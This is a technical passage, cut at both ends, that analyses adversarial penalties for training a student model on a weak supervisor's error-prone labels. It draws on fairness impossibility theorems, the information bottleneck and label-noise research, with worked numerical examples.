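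Log loss also reduces the problem with supervisors that are usually wrong in one class. If such a supervisor approves 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, the best student above λ = 1 gives "valid" a probability of 96% when the feedback is valid and 75% when it is invalid. The student always rates "valid" as more likely, but a reader can still tell from its confidence whether the feedback is valid.

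### Students that tie at the switch

At λ = 1, every student on the boundary has the same total. Louppe and colleagues mention that different solutions can also be equally good under their own objective, when a gain in accuracy exactly cancels a loss of independence.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) prove a closely related result in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. The information bottleneck compresses an input into a summary that still predicts the label. It maximises the information the summary has about the label, minus β times the information it has about the input. When the input fully determines the label, the trade-off curve between these two quantities is a straight line up to the point where the summary contains the whole label. Every β between 0 and 1 then gives the same summary and every β above 1 gives an empty one, so varying β cannot reach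 the points in between.

In a test on handwritten digits, the ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed one at β = 0, a compressed one with all ten digits separate, and an empty one. The collapse to the empty solution came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of 1, and the researchers attribute this difference to practical details of the optimisation. A real student trained on log loss might likewise switch solutions at a λ well away from 1, and somebody tuning λ could see no effect over a wide range and then a sudden change.

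They fixed this by penalising the *square* of the information. Each further bit then adds a larger penalty than the last, so intermediate solutions become optimal. On the digits, raising β from 0.05 to 2 reduced the number of clusters in the summary from ten to six, then three, then one.

For weak labels, the same change would mean minimising L_fit + λ · leakage². On the boundary in Example 1, L_fit is 0.722 − leakage, so the optimal leakage is 1/(2λ) bits once λ is above about 0.69. As λ grows further, leakage now falls smoothly towards zero but never reaches it.

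However, the leakage still doesn't determine how accurate the student is. In Example 1, two students can both leak 0.322 bits and have a loss of 0.4 bits but differ in accuracy.

- **The mixing student** imitates the supervisor on a random 45% of questions and gives 80% to the truth on the others. Its likelier answer is wrong on 8.9% of questions.
- **The hedging student** is certain of the weak label on 600 questions where the supervisor was right. On the other 400, which include all 200 errors evenly spread over the two answers, it says 50%. Forced to answer, it has to guess there, and it is wrong on 20% of all questions.

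The second student has learned where the errors might be but nothing about how to correct them, yet any penalty based on leakage is the same for both students. Kolchinsky and colleagues similarly warn that every point on their straight line has an uninteresting solution, which copies the label some of the time and outputs a constant otherwise, and that the objective gives this solution the same value as a useful one.

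### Adversaries that leave imitation optimal

The results so far assume that the adversary has the true label. If it has the weak label instead, the imitator has zero leakage as well as zero loss on the weak labels. Neither quantity can be negative, so no student has a lower total at any λ. In Example 1, the truthful student's total is 0.2 + 0.722λ if the training loss is the rate of disagreement with the weak labels, so it falls further behind the imitator as λ grows.

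The optimum is the same if the adversary has the whole question, because no student then gives it any extra information about the errors in the weak labels. Only the loss on weak labels is left to minimize, so a student that can imitate those labels will do so whatever λ is.

Giving the adversary the weak label or the question leaves the preference for imitation in place. This mistake would be easy to make in practice, because extra information seems to make the test stricter, and the weak label and the question are always available, whereas the true answer is expensive to obtain.

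### Why the truthful optimum is unstable

Louppe and colleagues used an alternating algorithm in which the adversary takes K steps for each classifier step. They note that nobody had proved that it converges for finite K. A small calculation shows what can go wrong with weak labels.

Suppose that training has found the truthful student in the version that counts disagreements, with λ = 1. On true "yes" questions, this student always answers "yes", and the adversary has learned that 20% of the labels there are wrong. The student never answers "no" to such a question, so the adversary's prediction for that case, t, is either left over from earlier training or arbitrary. But t determines whether the student stays truthful.

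If the student switched to "no" on a wrongly labelled question, its misfit term would fall by 1 and its penalty term would rise by log₂(t/0.2). This would lower the sum of the two terms if t is below 40%. If it switched to "no" on a correctly labelled question, its misfit term would rise by 1, but the adversary's prediction would be worse, so the penalty term would fall by log₂(0.8/(1 − t)). This would lower the sum if t is above 60%. The truthful student is therefore in equilibrium only if t, the adversary's prediction for an answer it never sees, is between 40% and 60%. In general, the range runs from 0.2 · 2^(1/λ) to 1 − 0.8 · 2^(−1/λ). At λ = 1/2 it is the single value 80%, and at λ = 10 it is 21% to 25%.

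An adversary learning from a truthful student most naturally learns to ignore the student's answer, which means t = 20%, outside the range for every λ. The penalty then has no effect, and the student goes back to repeating wrong labels because doing so improves its fit. Zhang and colleagues' projection doesn't help, because h is zero once the adversary ignores the output, so the projection removes nothing from the fit gradient.

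Suppose the adversary then adapts to the imitation, predicting an error with 95% probability whenever the student's answer is false and with 5% probability whenever it is true. The student's best reply is to contradict every label. This means answering truthfully where the label is wrong, so that the adversary predicts no error, and falsely where the label is correct, so that it predicts one. Contradicting the labels adds 1 to the student's misfit on each question but lowers its penalty by λ · log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2λ, so the student gains overall for any λ above roughly 0.24.

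The student that contradicts everything is wrong on 80% of questions. It also leaks the full 0.722 bits, because its answers are the weak labels inverted. Once the adversary has learned the reversed rule, fit and penalty both favour imitation, and the cycle begins again. With small steps the student may never complete the cycle, but fit and penalty still push it in these directions.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) makes the same criticism of training a model to maximise the adversary's loss. Suppose a hidden variable has three possible values and the first is the true one. An adversary that assigns them probabilities of 33%, 17% and 50% has clearly learned something, yet it has the same loss as one that assigns 33% to each. Raising the loss further favours an adversary that is confident and wrong, and anyone who notices this can reverse its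 predictions.

Roy and Boddeti also studied the smallest game of this kind they could build, with one weight each for the encoder (which produces the representation), the predictor and the adversary. With the predictor's weight held at zero, the other two circled the stationary point without settling there. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022), which covers training a classifier to work on a new data set, similarly shows that gradient descent can violate the conditions that guarantee the optimiser will converge.

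### What researchers do about it

Roy and Boddeti trained the encoder to make the adversary *uncertain* instead of wrong, by maximising the entropy of the adversary's prediction. This version converged in the small game. With the adversary above, it removes the reward for contradicting every label, because predictions of 95% and 5% have the same entropy. Against an ideal adversary, the two objectives are identical, since the average entropy of its predictions is H(E | S, Y), so the change affects how training reaches the optimum but doesn't move the optimum.

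The entropy of the adversary's prediction is highest at 50%, but an adversary that can't tell which of the supervisor's labels are wrong should predict the supervisor's error rate, 20%. A student that maximizes entropy against an imperfect adversary would therefore aim at the wrong target. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) introduces a form of entropy whose peak can lie elsewhere, to concentrate the adversary's confusion on similar classes. One could also put the peak at the supervisor's error rate.

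Entropy also needs no labels for the hidden variable, which Roy and Boddeti count as an advantage. It would let a student train on questions whose error indicator nobody knows. That advantage disappears here because the only adversary worth using needs the true answer, and the true answer together with the weak label already gives the error indicator.

The evidence that maximising entropy hides more is mixed. One test uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs showing 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five. The goal is a representation that reveals the group but hides the kind. In Klein and Nabi's comparison, an adversary identified the kind 80% of the time after loss-maximising training and 16% of the time after entropy-maximising training, while accuracy on the group was 74% and 71% respectively. Guessing the kind from the group alone would be right 20% of the time, so the 16%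 result suggests that the representation revealed little besides the group.

The two papers report different results on face photographs, where the hidden variable is the direction of the light. Roy and Boddeti report that the adversary's accuracy fell from 57% to 40%, but Klein and Nabi's table lists 57% for both methods. The papers' results differ similarly on a data set of German bank customers. In all of these tests, the hidden variable is something like lighting or gender. A supervisor's errors may be harder to hide, because the labels the student is fitting contain them.

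Zhang and colleagues adjusted the training schedule. Their method ran into local minima and often produced models that were closer to independence from gender overall than to independence among people with the same true income, even though the adversary had the true incomes. With weak labels, the same failure would leave a student trained for the truth-informed condition near the output-only one, which can favour the imitator. They found that it helped to raise α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps and to shrink the predictor's step size to avoid divergence.

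The final model in "Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" predicted incomes with 84.5% accuracy, against 86.0% without the adversary, and its error rates for men and women were nearly equal. They became so partly because the model made new mistakes about women. Among people with low incomes, it wrongly placed 6.5% of women in the high bracket, up from 2.5%, and 7.0% of men, down from 9.2%. The paper still describes the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

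Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine gradients from several nearby points into each step. This improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations. To make training faster and more stable, *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021) updates the classifier and adversary at once, reversing the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the classifier. Particle physicists also widely use methods that have no adversary, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field's techniques. One is to train on samples in which the quantity the classifier should ignore is deliberately varied.

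*TEA* (2026), on removing concepts from image generators, uses a different game, in which usefulness is a constraint the model must satisfy rather than a loss to keep reducing. It proves that, if both models have enough capacity, this game has an equilibrium in which the adversary gives 50% to everything. The equivalent for weak labels would be to require a misfit of at most 20% and give no reward for reducing it further. A truthful student would meet this requirement, and it would gain nothing by going back to imitating the weak labels once the adversary gave 50% to everything. However, setting the limit would require knowing the supervisor's error rate.

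### Choosing the weight

In the physics experiments by Louppe and colleagues, the classifier had to recognise the debris of a particular particle, whether or not other collisions had happened at the same moment. They started from a trained classifier, added the adversary at several values of λ, and compared how strong the evidence for a new particle would be. The measure peaked at about 7 without the adversary and at about 7.8 with λ = 10. With λ = 500 the peak was lower, because the classifier gave up too much accuracy. (These weights aren't comparable with the ones in the table above, since they depend on the units of the two losses.)

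They could choose λ this way because they had an independent measure of what they wanted. With weak labels, neither the student's fit nor the adversary's loss is enough to choose λ. The fit is best at λ = 0, where the student copies every weak label. The adversary's loss is highest for any student that reveals nothing about the labels' errors, including one that answers "yes" to every question. Choosing λ therefore requires measuring the student's accuracy on a further set of questions with known answers, separate from those used to train the adversary.

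## Impossibility theorems for fair representations and what carries over

Fairness researchers use the same kind of penalty to keep predictions from revealing people's demographic groups. They have proved limits on how well any model that hides the group can perform, regardless of the penalty weight or how well the model is trained. Applying these results to weak labels requires checking what each term stands for in the new setting, and some of the conclusions change.

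### Fairness criteria

Much of the modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts used to score how likely a defendant was to reoffend. As Smola and Smola recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that it had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, since equal fractions of Black and white defendants with that score went on to reoffend. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Three are relevant here:

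- **Demographic parity**, or independence: the model says "yes" equally often in both groups.
- **Equalized odds**, or separation: among people with the same true outcome, the model says "yes" equally often in both groups.
- **Sufficiency**: among people with the same score, the true outcome is "yes" equally often in both groups.

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is "yes", and the base-rate gap is the difference between two groups' base rates. A perfect predictor's rate of "yes" predictions in each group equals that group's base rate, so it violates demographic parity whenever there is a gap, but it always satisfies equalized odds.

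Researchers often train an encoder to turn each person's data into features that hide the person's group, instead of constraining one model at a time. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, every classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon trace this approach back to at least 2013, and many later versions train the encoder against an adversary.

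### From groups of people to right and wrong labels

For weak labels, the two groups are the questions the supervisor got right and the questions it got wrong. The target is the weak label, because the student trains on it.

| Fairness | Weak labels |
|---|---|
| Group | Error indicator (E) |
| Target | Weak label (W) |
| Prediction | Student output (S) |
| Error rate | Misfit |
| Demographic parity | S ⊥ E, tested by the output-only adversary |
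| Equalized odds | S ⊥ E given W, tested by the label-informed adversary |

The weak labels in Example 2 are "yes" on 90% of the questions the supervisor got wrong and 60% of those it got right, so the base-rate gap is 0.3. In Example 1, both rates are 50% and the gap is zero.

### Zhao and Gordon's theorem

Zhao and Gordon prove that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap. For weak labels, write b₁ for the share of "yes" among the wrong labels and b₀ for the share among the right ones, and let m₁ and m₀ be the student's misfit on each. The theorem becomes

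m₁ + m₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| whenever S ⊥ E.

The proof starts from parity, which means that the student outputs "yes" at the same rate, s, in both groups. Within a group, each disagreement with the weak labels changes the number of "yes" answers by one, so the misfit is at least |b₁ − s| in one group and |b₀ − s| in the other. By the triangle inequality, these two bounds add up to at least |b₁ − b₀|.

This argument holds for any student design and any value of λ. It also extends to students that satisfy parity only roughly. If the student's rates of "yes" differ by d between the groups, the bound falls to |b₁ − b₀| − d. The perfect imitator in Example 2 has d = 0.3, so the bound is zero, which matches the imitator's actual misfit.

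In Example 1 the bound is zero to begin with, so the theorem puts no limit on fit there.

### The best fit under parity in Example 2

Adding the two error rates gives the 200 wrong labels as much weight as the 800 right ones, whereas the misfit counts every question equally. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, work out the exact minimum with groups weighted by size. When the inputs settle the target and the answers are yes or no, it is the smallest value over s of

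0.2 · |0.9 − s| + 0.8 · |0.6 − s|.

Raising s above 0.6 reduces the misfit on the wrong labels by 0.2 per unit but increases it on the right ones by 0.8, so the best choice is s = 0.6. The misfit is then 0.2 · 0.3 = 6%.

Xian and colleagues also derive the predictor that reaches the minimum. Here it repeats all 800 right labels and changes a random third of the 180 false "yes" labels to "no". All 60 changes are corrections, so the student is right on 860 questions, an accuracy of 86% against the supervisor's 80%.

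So the output-only penalty can improve a student, but for a reason that has little to do with truth. Parity requires the same rate of "yes" answers in both groups, and changing answers in the smaller group achieves this with the fewest changes. When the supervisor is right more than half the time, the smaller group consists of the wrong labels, so each change corrects an error. The best-fitting student corrects a share of the errors equal to the base-rate gap, which is 30% in Example 2 and none in Example 1. If the supervisor were wrong more than half the time, the student would change right labels instead.

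The penalty also doesn't necessarily correct the most harmful errors. The judge modelled earlier approves 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, and 7.5% of feedback is invalid. Out of 1,000 pieces, it wrongly rejects 37 and wrongly approves about 56. The best fit under parity corrects about 35 of the wrong rejections and none of the wrong approvals.

The truthful student in Example 2 doesn't satisfy parity, because its rates of "yes" in the two groups are 60% and 10%, a gap of 0.5. The same calculation with the truth as the target shows that any student satisfying parity is wrong on at least 0.2 · 0.5 = 10% of questions. One such student reaches this bound, with 90% accuracy, but its misfit is 10%, so the student with 86% accuracy has a lower loss on the weak labels.

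That student still repeats 140 of the supervisor's 200 errors. An adversary with the true answers would get 0.353 bits per question from it, compared with 0.592 from the perfect imitator.

With a finite penalty, the student doesn't quite reach that point. Suppose it can recognise the wrong labels and minimises misfit plus λ times its leakage to the output-only adversary. Setting the derivative to zero gives the following path.

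| λ | Misfit | Wrong labels corrected, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or less | 0% | 0 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 0.3% | 3 | 80.3% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 25 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 41 | 84.1% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 56 | 85.6% |
| no limit | 6% | 60 | 86% |

Each further correction close to parity removes almost no leakage but still reduces fit by as much as earlier corrections did. Raising λ moves the student's accuracy closer to 86% but never past it.

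### The same limit in bits

A student that outputs probabilities, or an adversary that sees activations, needs a more general version. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, consider any representation Z that is independent of the group. They prove that the most it can reveal about the target is the target's entropy minus the base-rate gap times the group's entropy. In Example 2 this is

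H(W) − 0.3 · H(E) = 0.925 − 0.217 = 0.708 bits.

Any student whose output is independent of E therefore has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.217 bits per question. One student that reaches the limit uses just three probabilities:

| Student's probability of "yes" | Questions labelled correctly | Questions labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 480, all labelled "yes" | 120, all labelled "yes" |
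| 20% | 240, all labelled "no" | 60, all labelled "yes" |
| 0% | 80, all labelled "no" | 20, all labelled "no" |

The three rows hold 60%, 30% and 10% of each column, so the probability carries no information about E. All the loss comes from the middle row, where the student assigns the same probability to 300 questions, 240 labeled "no" and 60 labeled "yes". The true answer to all 300 is "no". If the student has to choose an answer on these questions, it outputs "no", which makes it the student with 6% misfit again.

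Zhao, Dan and colleagues also prove that a representation with full information about the target must contain all the information the target contains about the group. For weak labels, this information is I(E; W), which is 0.054 bits for the perfect imitator. Removing those 0.054 bits reduces fit by 0.217 bits, so the student in the table has a lower total than the imitator only when λ is above about 4.

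### Two conditions at once

Smola and Smola prove that, in the fairness setting, imposing two conditions does not fix the weakness of imposing one. If features are independent of the group both overall and among people with the same outcome, and the base rates differ between groups, the features carry no signal about the outcome.

To prove this for yes-or-no predictions, suppose the model predicts "yes" for a share t of the people whose outcome is "yes" and a share f of those whose outcome is "no". Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups. A group with base rate p then receives "yes" at the rate f + p(t − f), so the two groups' rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in their base rates. Demographic parity requires the two rates to be equal. If the base rates differ, t must therefore equal f, which makes the prediction independent of the outcome.

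The theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome, so here the outcome can be the weak label W or the truth Y. In Example 2, the gap is 0.3 for the weak label and 0.5 for the truth. A student that leaks nothing to either the output-only adversary or the truth-informed one must therefore say "yes" equally often in all four rows of the example, regardless of the truth or the weak label. The same result holds if the label-informed adversary replaces the truth-informed one. In Example 1, where the gaps are zero, the truthful student passes the first pair of tests and the perfect imitator passes the second.

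Random errors lead to this result even when only one of the two conditions is imposed. If the errors in Example 2 are random within each true class, every student already leaks nothing to the truth-informed adversary on new questions. The output-only penalty imposes the second condition, and as λ grows, it forces the student to give up all its signal. The 6% student is unavailable because nobody can tell from a new question whether its label will be wrong. The best remaining fit is to answer "yes" to every question, which gives a misfit of 34% and an accuracy of 50%.

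The truthful student's total is 0.2 + 0.129λ and the always-"yes" student's total is 0.34, so the always-"yes" student's total is lower once λ passes about 1.1, which is not an extreme penalty. Without the penalty, the truthful student would fit these questions best.

Another impossibility result for weak labels doesn't require a base-rate gap. If a student leaks nothing to either the truth-informed adversary or the label-informed one, it has learned nothing. Leaking nothing to the truth-informed adversary means that its rate of "yes" doesn't change with the weak label when the truth is fixed. Leaking nothing to the label-informed adversary means that the rate doesn't change with the truth when the weak label is fixed. Since all four combinations of truth and weak label occur, the rate must be the same for all of them. The result also holds in Example 1.

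Requiring both separation and sufficiency is more promising. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, only scores that determine the outcome satisfy both. With the truth as the outcome, a student in Example 2 must be always right or always wrong if it leaks nothing to the truth-informed adversary and as much as the truth does (0.129 bits) to the output-only adversary. A student that outputs "yes" for every question fails this combined test, although it passes the truth-informed test alone. But whoever runs the combined test needs the true answers to a sample of questions, and could use them to measure the student's accuracy directly.

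### The straight-line trade-off

Approximate fairness leaves room for some signal. For a yes-or-no decision, Smola and Smola define three quantities:

- ε is the difference between the groups' overall rates of "yes".
- ρ is the larger of the two differences between the groups among people with the same outcome.
- The signal in a group is the rate of "yes" among people whose outcome is "yes" minus the rate among people whose outcome is "no".

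They prove that, in each group,

|signal| ≤ (ε + ρ) / base-rate gap.

A model can reach this limit exactly while keeping ρ at zero. Taking any model that satisfies equalized odds and replacing its answer with a fixed one for a random share of people shrinks the signal and ε in the same proportion. As that share grows, the two fall along a straight line to zero.

With the truth as the outcome in Example 2, the truthful student is at the top of this line, with a signal of 1, an ε of 0.5 and a ρ of zero. If ε must be 0.1, the line allows a signal of 0.2. A student can achieve this by answering truthfully on a random 20% of questions and saying "yes" to the rest, which gives it an accuracy of 60%. A further bound from Smola and Smola implies that no student with the same ε can be more accurate while ρ stays at zero. When ρ is unrestricted, 90% accuracy is possible even under exact parity, so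 most of the loss of accuracy comes from requiring both kinds of independence.

A real model usually can't predict the outcome perfectly, so its line ends before the signal reaches 1. Smola and Smola computed the trade-off on three datasets by applying thresholds to a trained model's scores, where the thresholds could differ between the groups. The last column of the table shows the most signal a rule can keep when ρ is zero.

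| Dataset | Groups | Base-rate gap | Signal where the line ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | men and women | 0.199 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.31 |
| ACS PUMS (Californian incomes) | white and non-white respondents | 0.086 | 0.64 |

Beyond that point, more signal requires unequal error rates, and the frontier bends below the line. On fresh data, the rules at the end of the line had 1.09, 1.87 and 1.005 times the unfairness that the line implies for their signal. The 1.87 is for COMPAS, where Smola and Smola consider the data too noisy to tell whether the rule is on the line.

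They also trained three kinds of fair encoder, one of them with an adversary. Every result was below the line, as the algebra guarantees, but most were well below it, which means these encoders lost much more signal than the theorem requires.

Zhao and Gordon saw something similar on the Adult data. They trained an adversary to recognise gender from the last hidden layer. Raising the adversary's weight to 5 cut the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 0.189 to 0.032 and increased the error rate from 15.7% to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 cut the difference only slightly further, to 0.028, but increased the error rate to 20.1%. At that weight, the two groups' error rates added up to 0.360, about twice the theorem's lower bound. A student trained against an error-predicting adversary may also fall well short of the optimum for Example 2.

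In all three datasets, the line ended at the most signal that the scores offered in the harder group. Equal error rates therefore left that group no worse off, but the easier group had to get worse to match. A similar limit applies to weak labels, where the harder group is probably the questions the supervisor got wrong. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of questions, and a student is right on 95% of those and 70% of the others, with the same rates for true "yes" and true "no". The student's accuracy is 90%. If it can't improve on the harder questions, its accuracy has to fall to 70% on both groups for it to leak nothing to the truth-informed adversary. The truthful student avoids this loss because it is right on every question in both groups.

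### Where the analogy breaks

Correcting the record of a person's income doesn't change their gender, but correcting a weak label moves the question from one group to the other, because E is defined by comparing the weak label with the truth. The base-rate gap for weak labels therefore depends on which questions the supervisor gets wrong, and two supervisors with the same accuracy can have gaps of 0 and 0.3 on the same questions.

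Zhao and Gordon suggest removing the conflict between accuracy and parity by reweighting the training examples to balance the base rates. In Example 2, one could do this by reducing the weight of the false "yes" labels until "yes" made up 60% of both groups. But the perfect imitator would then satisfy parity on the reweighted data, so the output-only penalty would no longer correct any errors.

The other difference is that fairness research usually has one label, which serves as both the training target and the truth. Conditioning on that label is the standard way around Zhao and Gordon's theorem. Zhao, Coston and colleagues show that if the features have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, the lower bound falls to zero and a perfect predictor is possible again. With weak labels, one can condition on either the training target, W, or the truth. A literal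 translation conditions on W, and the perfect predictor it allows is one that reproduces W, including its errors.

Conditioning on the truth instead makes the base-rate gap 1, the largest possible. Among questions whose true answer is "yes", all the right labels are "yes" and all the wrong ones are "no", and the reverse holds among questions whose true answer is "no". Zhao and Gordon's theorem therefore gives its strongest bound within each true class, and weighting by group size gives the same 20% minimum misfit as before.

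| Condition | Base-rate gap for W | Least misfit, Example 1 | Least misfit, Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S ⊥ E | 0 in Example 1, 0.3 in Example 2 | 0% | 6% |
| S ⊥ E given W | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| S ⊥ E given Y | 1 within each true class | 20% | 20% |

Every question in a true class has the same true answer, so the truth has no gap within that class. Conditioning on Y therefore maximizes the conflict with the weak labels and removes the conflict with the truth.

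## Whether giving up fit costs real accuracy

Zhao and Gordon's bound counts errors against the training labels, so with weak labels it limits how well a student can fit them, which may differ from how accurate the student can be. The loss in fit from a constraint is the increase in misfit, and the loss in accuracy is the decrease in the share of correct answers. A constraint can also increase that share.

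For yes-or-no questions, each disagreement with a weak label either corrects a wrong label or contradicts a right one. Corrections add correct answers and contradictions remove them, so

student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = misfit − 2 · (right labels contradicted),

with all quantities as shares of the questions. A misfit of 6% can therefore mean anything from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 6 points.

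Example 2 has students at both ends of this range. The best-fitting student under the output-only requirement changes 60 false "yes" labels to "no" and is 86% accurate. Another student could change 60 of the 480 correct "yes" labels to "no" and be 74% accurate. Both agree with 94% of the weak labels and say "no" to 60 questions labelled "yes", so we can't tell from their answers and the weak labels alone which one beats the supervisor. The result that improvement equals misfit doesn't help here, because it covers students trained only to fit the labels.

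### A constraint that recovers the best classifier

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask whether a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate when the training labels are biased. In their model, a share r of people belong to group B and the rest to group A. The best possible classifier predicts "yes" for the same fraction of each group. It still misclassifies a random share η of each group, because the available information doesn't fully determine the outcome.

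The labels for group A are correct. In group B, some examples may be missing from the training data, at rates that can differ between true "yes" and true "no" cases. A biased labeller then changes each remaining "yes" in group B to "no" with probability ν. The classifier must satisfy equal opportunity, which means that among people labelled "yes", it must predict "yes" equally often in both groups. Whoever trains the classifier checks this on the biased labels, because they have no others.

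Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and half of each group would repay. The best classifier misclassifies 10% of people, and no examples are missing. The labeller changes 60% of the "yes" labels in group B to "no".

Of the 100 people in group B whom the best classifier would approve, 90 would repay, but only 36 of those 90 are still labeled "yes". An unconstrained classifier fits these labels best by rejecting everyone in group B. Under equal opportunity, it would then have to reject everyone in group A too, which would worsen its fit to the labels.

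| Classifier | Disagreements with the recorded labels | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit without a constraint | 120 | 180 |
| Best fit under equal opportunity | 148 | 100 |
| "No" to everyone | 440 | 500 |

The constraint costs 28 disagreements in fit and removes 80 true errors. The classifier it selects is the best possible one.

Blum and Stangl prove when this happens. If no examples are missing, the condition is

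(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

The left side is 0.584 in the loan example. With the same error rates, it stays positive until group B makes up about 74% of the applicants. Beyond that point, the best fit under the constraint is to reject everyone in both groups. When examples are also missing, two similar inequalities must hold. Both hold whenever group B is at most a third of the population, η is below 25%, and some correct "yes" labels remain, no matter how many examples are missing or how many labels are wrong.

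Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, let the best classifier's error rate vary from person to person. The same inequalities guarantee recovery if η is replaced by an upper limit on that rate. They prove that the inequalities are also necessary when the rate is constant. If the classifier may decline to answer uncertain cases, the constraint recovers the best answers on the rest, even for arbitrary data. All these results assume that the best classifier satisfies the constraint on the true data.

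If η is zero and no examples are missing, the condition reduces to rν < 1/2, which means that fewer than half of the examples whose true label is "yes" are labeled wrong. The truth-informed penalty for weak labels has a similar requirement, that the supervisor be wrong less than half the time in each class.

### Whether the truth passes

Blum and Stangl identify two ways a constraint can fail to recover the best classifier. That classifier may violate the constraint on the biased data, or another classifier may satisfy the constraint and fit the biased labels better.

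In the loan example, the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. The labeller's only errors are turning some "yes" labels into "no" at random, so the people still labelled "yes" in each group are a random sample of those who would repay. The classifier predicts "yes" for 90% of them in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among people labelled "no", but the classifier predicts "yes" for 10% of them in group A and 40% in group B, because many people labelled "no" in group B would repay.

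Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, regardless of the labels. The best classifier here approves half of each group, so it satisfies parity, and it fits the labels best among classifiers that do. But the best classifier can violate parity when examples are missing. Blum and Stangl give a case in which half of group B's true "yes" examples are missing, so a perfect classifier approves half of group A but only a third of the remaining group B. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for demographic parity imply that the best classifier can be recovered even in this case, which is possible only if one measures parity on the original population.

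Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, reach similar conclusions by a different method. When a labeller rejects qualified members of the disadvantaged group, classifiers trained for demographic parity or equal true-positive rates still meet those constraints on unbiased data, but classifiers trained for equal false-positive rates or equalized odds don't. Different constraints hold under other kinds of error.

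The same test applies to the requirements on a student. The last column gives the accuracy of the student that best fits the weak labels among those that meet the requirement.

| Requirement | Does the truthful student pass? | Accuracy of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| S ⊥ E | Example 1: yes; Example 2: no | Example 1: 80%; Example 2: 86% |
| S ⊥ E given Y | Yes in both | 100% in both |
| S ⊥ E given W | No in both | 80% in both |

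In Example 2, the output-only requirement improves the student but can't make it truthful, because a truthful student would fail the requirement. In Example 1, the truthful student passes, but so does the perfect imitator, which fits the weak labels better. Only conditioning on the truth avoids both problems, and the student then loses 20 points of fit and gains 20 points of accuracy.

Blum and Stangl could condition on the biased labels because their labeller makes only one kind of mistake and group B has correct labels as well as wrong ones. If questions are instead grouped by whether their weak labels are right or wrong, every label in the second group is wrong. A truthful student then answers "yes" to every question labelled "yes" in the first group and to none of those labelled "yes" in the second.

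### Constraints that lower both fit and accuracy

A small change to the loan example stops equal opportunity from recovering the best classifier. If the labeller instead turns 60% of group B's true "no" labels into "yes", the best classifier says "yes" to 90% of the people labelled "yes" in group A but only 60% in group B, which violates the constraint. The classifier that best fits the labels under the constraint makes 160 true errors, compared with 180 without the constraint and 100 for the best classifier.

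Enforcing a fairness constraint on noisy labels can also be worse than having no constraint. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, consider two identical groups, one with correct labels and one in which some labels are flipped at random in both directions. Suppose a classifier applies one rule to both groups, predicting "yes" for a share t of the true "yes" cases and a share f of the true "no" cases. Among people labelled "yes", its rate of "yes" predictions is t in the clean group. In the noisy group, the rate is a weighted average of t and f, because some of those labels are false. The two rates can be equal only if t = f, so the classifier's predictions must be unrelated to the true labels.

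Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in the Adult income data and found that enforcing equal opportunity reduced the classifier's accuracy for women from 91.6% to 88.3%. For men, whose labels were untouched, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, and the share of men with a true label of "no" who were classified as "yes" rose from 47% to 84%. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct noisy labels, cites several other studies in which parity constraints reduced accuracy for groups with clean labels.

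A heavy output-only penalty does the same when the errors in Example 2 are random. It favours the student that always answers "yes", which fits the weak labels less well and is less accurate than the truthful student.

The choice of examples can also make the true labels violate a fairness constraint. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) studies data from a world that satisfies demographic parity. If only the labels are biased, the same people remain in the data, so the true labels still satisfy parity. If some people are missing in a biased way, the true labels can violate parity among those who remain, and enforcing it then overcorrects. In the paper's tests on artificial data, the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues performed best overall when the labels were biased, but struggled when the selection was biased.

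For weak labels, the selection problem arises in the sample of questions with known answers. Suppose that in Example 1 the sample includes the supervisor's false "yes" labels at twice the rate of its false "no" labels. The true answer is then "yes" for a third of the sampled errors and half of the sampled correct labels, so the truthful student fails the output-only test. It passes the truth-informed test on any sample, because it gives the same answer to all questions with the same true answer.

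### Data with two sets of labels

Researchers can measure lost fit to the weak labels separately from lost real accuracy when they have both the labels used in training and better ones. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a data set of 856 students that included people's predictions of how each student would do at school and the actual results. They trained models on the predictions, which are real weak labels from humans, and applied several fairness methods at different strengths.

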